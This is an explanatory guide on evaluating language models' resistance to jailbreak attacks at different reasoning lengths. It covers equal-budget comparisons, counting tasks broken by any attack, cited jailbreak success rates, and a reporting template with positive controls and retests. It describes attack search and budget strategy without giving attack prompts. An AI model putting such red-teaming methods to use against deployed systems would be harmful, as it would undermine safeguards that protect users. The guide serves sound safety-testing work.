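Two results are comparable only if both come from the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study by Huang and colleagues in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack was scored on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, and the older attack on a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 of them will include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. A tester would make the same mistake by attacking a model once with long reasoning and 50 times with short reasoning, then comparing the single result with the best of the 50.

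### Counting the best attack on each task

As with images, the tester should count a task as broken if any attack breaks it, because two attacks that each break half the tasks may together break all of them. Reporting only the best single attack can reverse the apparent effect of reasoning, as in this invented example with 100 tasks.

| | Attack A breaks | Attack B breaks | Best single attack | Both attacks together |
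|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | Tasks 1–50 | Tasks 1–50 | 50% | 50% |
| Long reasoning | Tasks 1–40 | Tasks 41–80 | 40% | 80% |

Long reasoning makes the model look more robust when we measure only the best single attack, but much less robust when we count every task that either attack breaks. The combined rate is the right measure for an attacker who can run both attacks, and the budget reported with it should be the sum of both attacks' budgets. Both reasoning levels should be tested against the same set of attacks, because adding an attack can raise the combined rate but can't lower it.

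The set of attacks should include different kinds. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts against two Claude models, while an iterative search succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of requests across three.

### A reporting template

Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Without both counts, nobody else can calculate the upper limit. The template below covers the whole procedure. The tester should fill in its first row before the attacks begin.

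| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Task, rule, attacker's knowledge and control, budget, definition of success, and a prediction that could turn out false |
| Model | Version, test date, settings, and which safeguards were on |
| Reasoning | Levels requested, and the actual length of the chains |
| Comparisons | No, short and long reasoning on the same weights, plus another defense with equal compute |
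| Ordinary use | Scores on harmless tasks at each level, including tasks that look like attacks |
| Attack | Its objective, whether it could see the chain, how many chains it averaged over, and whether the tester re-tuned it at each level |
| Search | People and attacker models used, number of separate runs, practice tries, tries against the target, and total compute |
| Grading | Error rates at each reasoning level, and how many successes people checked |
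| Warning signs | Results for fixed attacks, plain repetition and a doubled budget |
| Positive control | The planted weakness, and how often the search and a random attack found it at each level |
| Result | Tasks broken by any attack, out of how many, with the curve of success against budget |
| Uncertainty | What counts as one independent trial, the number of trials, and the 95% upper limit |
| Scope | The highest compute and attacker budget tested, with no claim beyond them |
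| Retest | Which changes cancel the result, and who repeats the test |

A conclusion about the email assistant might then read: "In version 2.1, raising the reasoning limit from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens reduced the number of inboxes broken within 50 tries from 40 out of 100 to 18. The search found the planted weakness in 92 inboxes at the lower limit and 89 at the higher." These numbers are invented, but anyone with access to the same version could try to refute such a claim.

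The result no longer holds once the developer changes the model, its standing instructions, its safeguards or its default reasoning level. The quickest retest is to replay the attacks that worked before, since the weakness remains if any of them still works. Even if none works, the tester has to run a new search, partly on tasks the developer has never seen. The tester also has to repeat the positive control, because a change as small as a new message format can stop an attack from working without making the model any safer.
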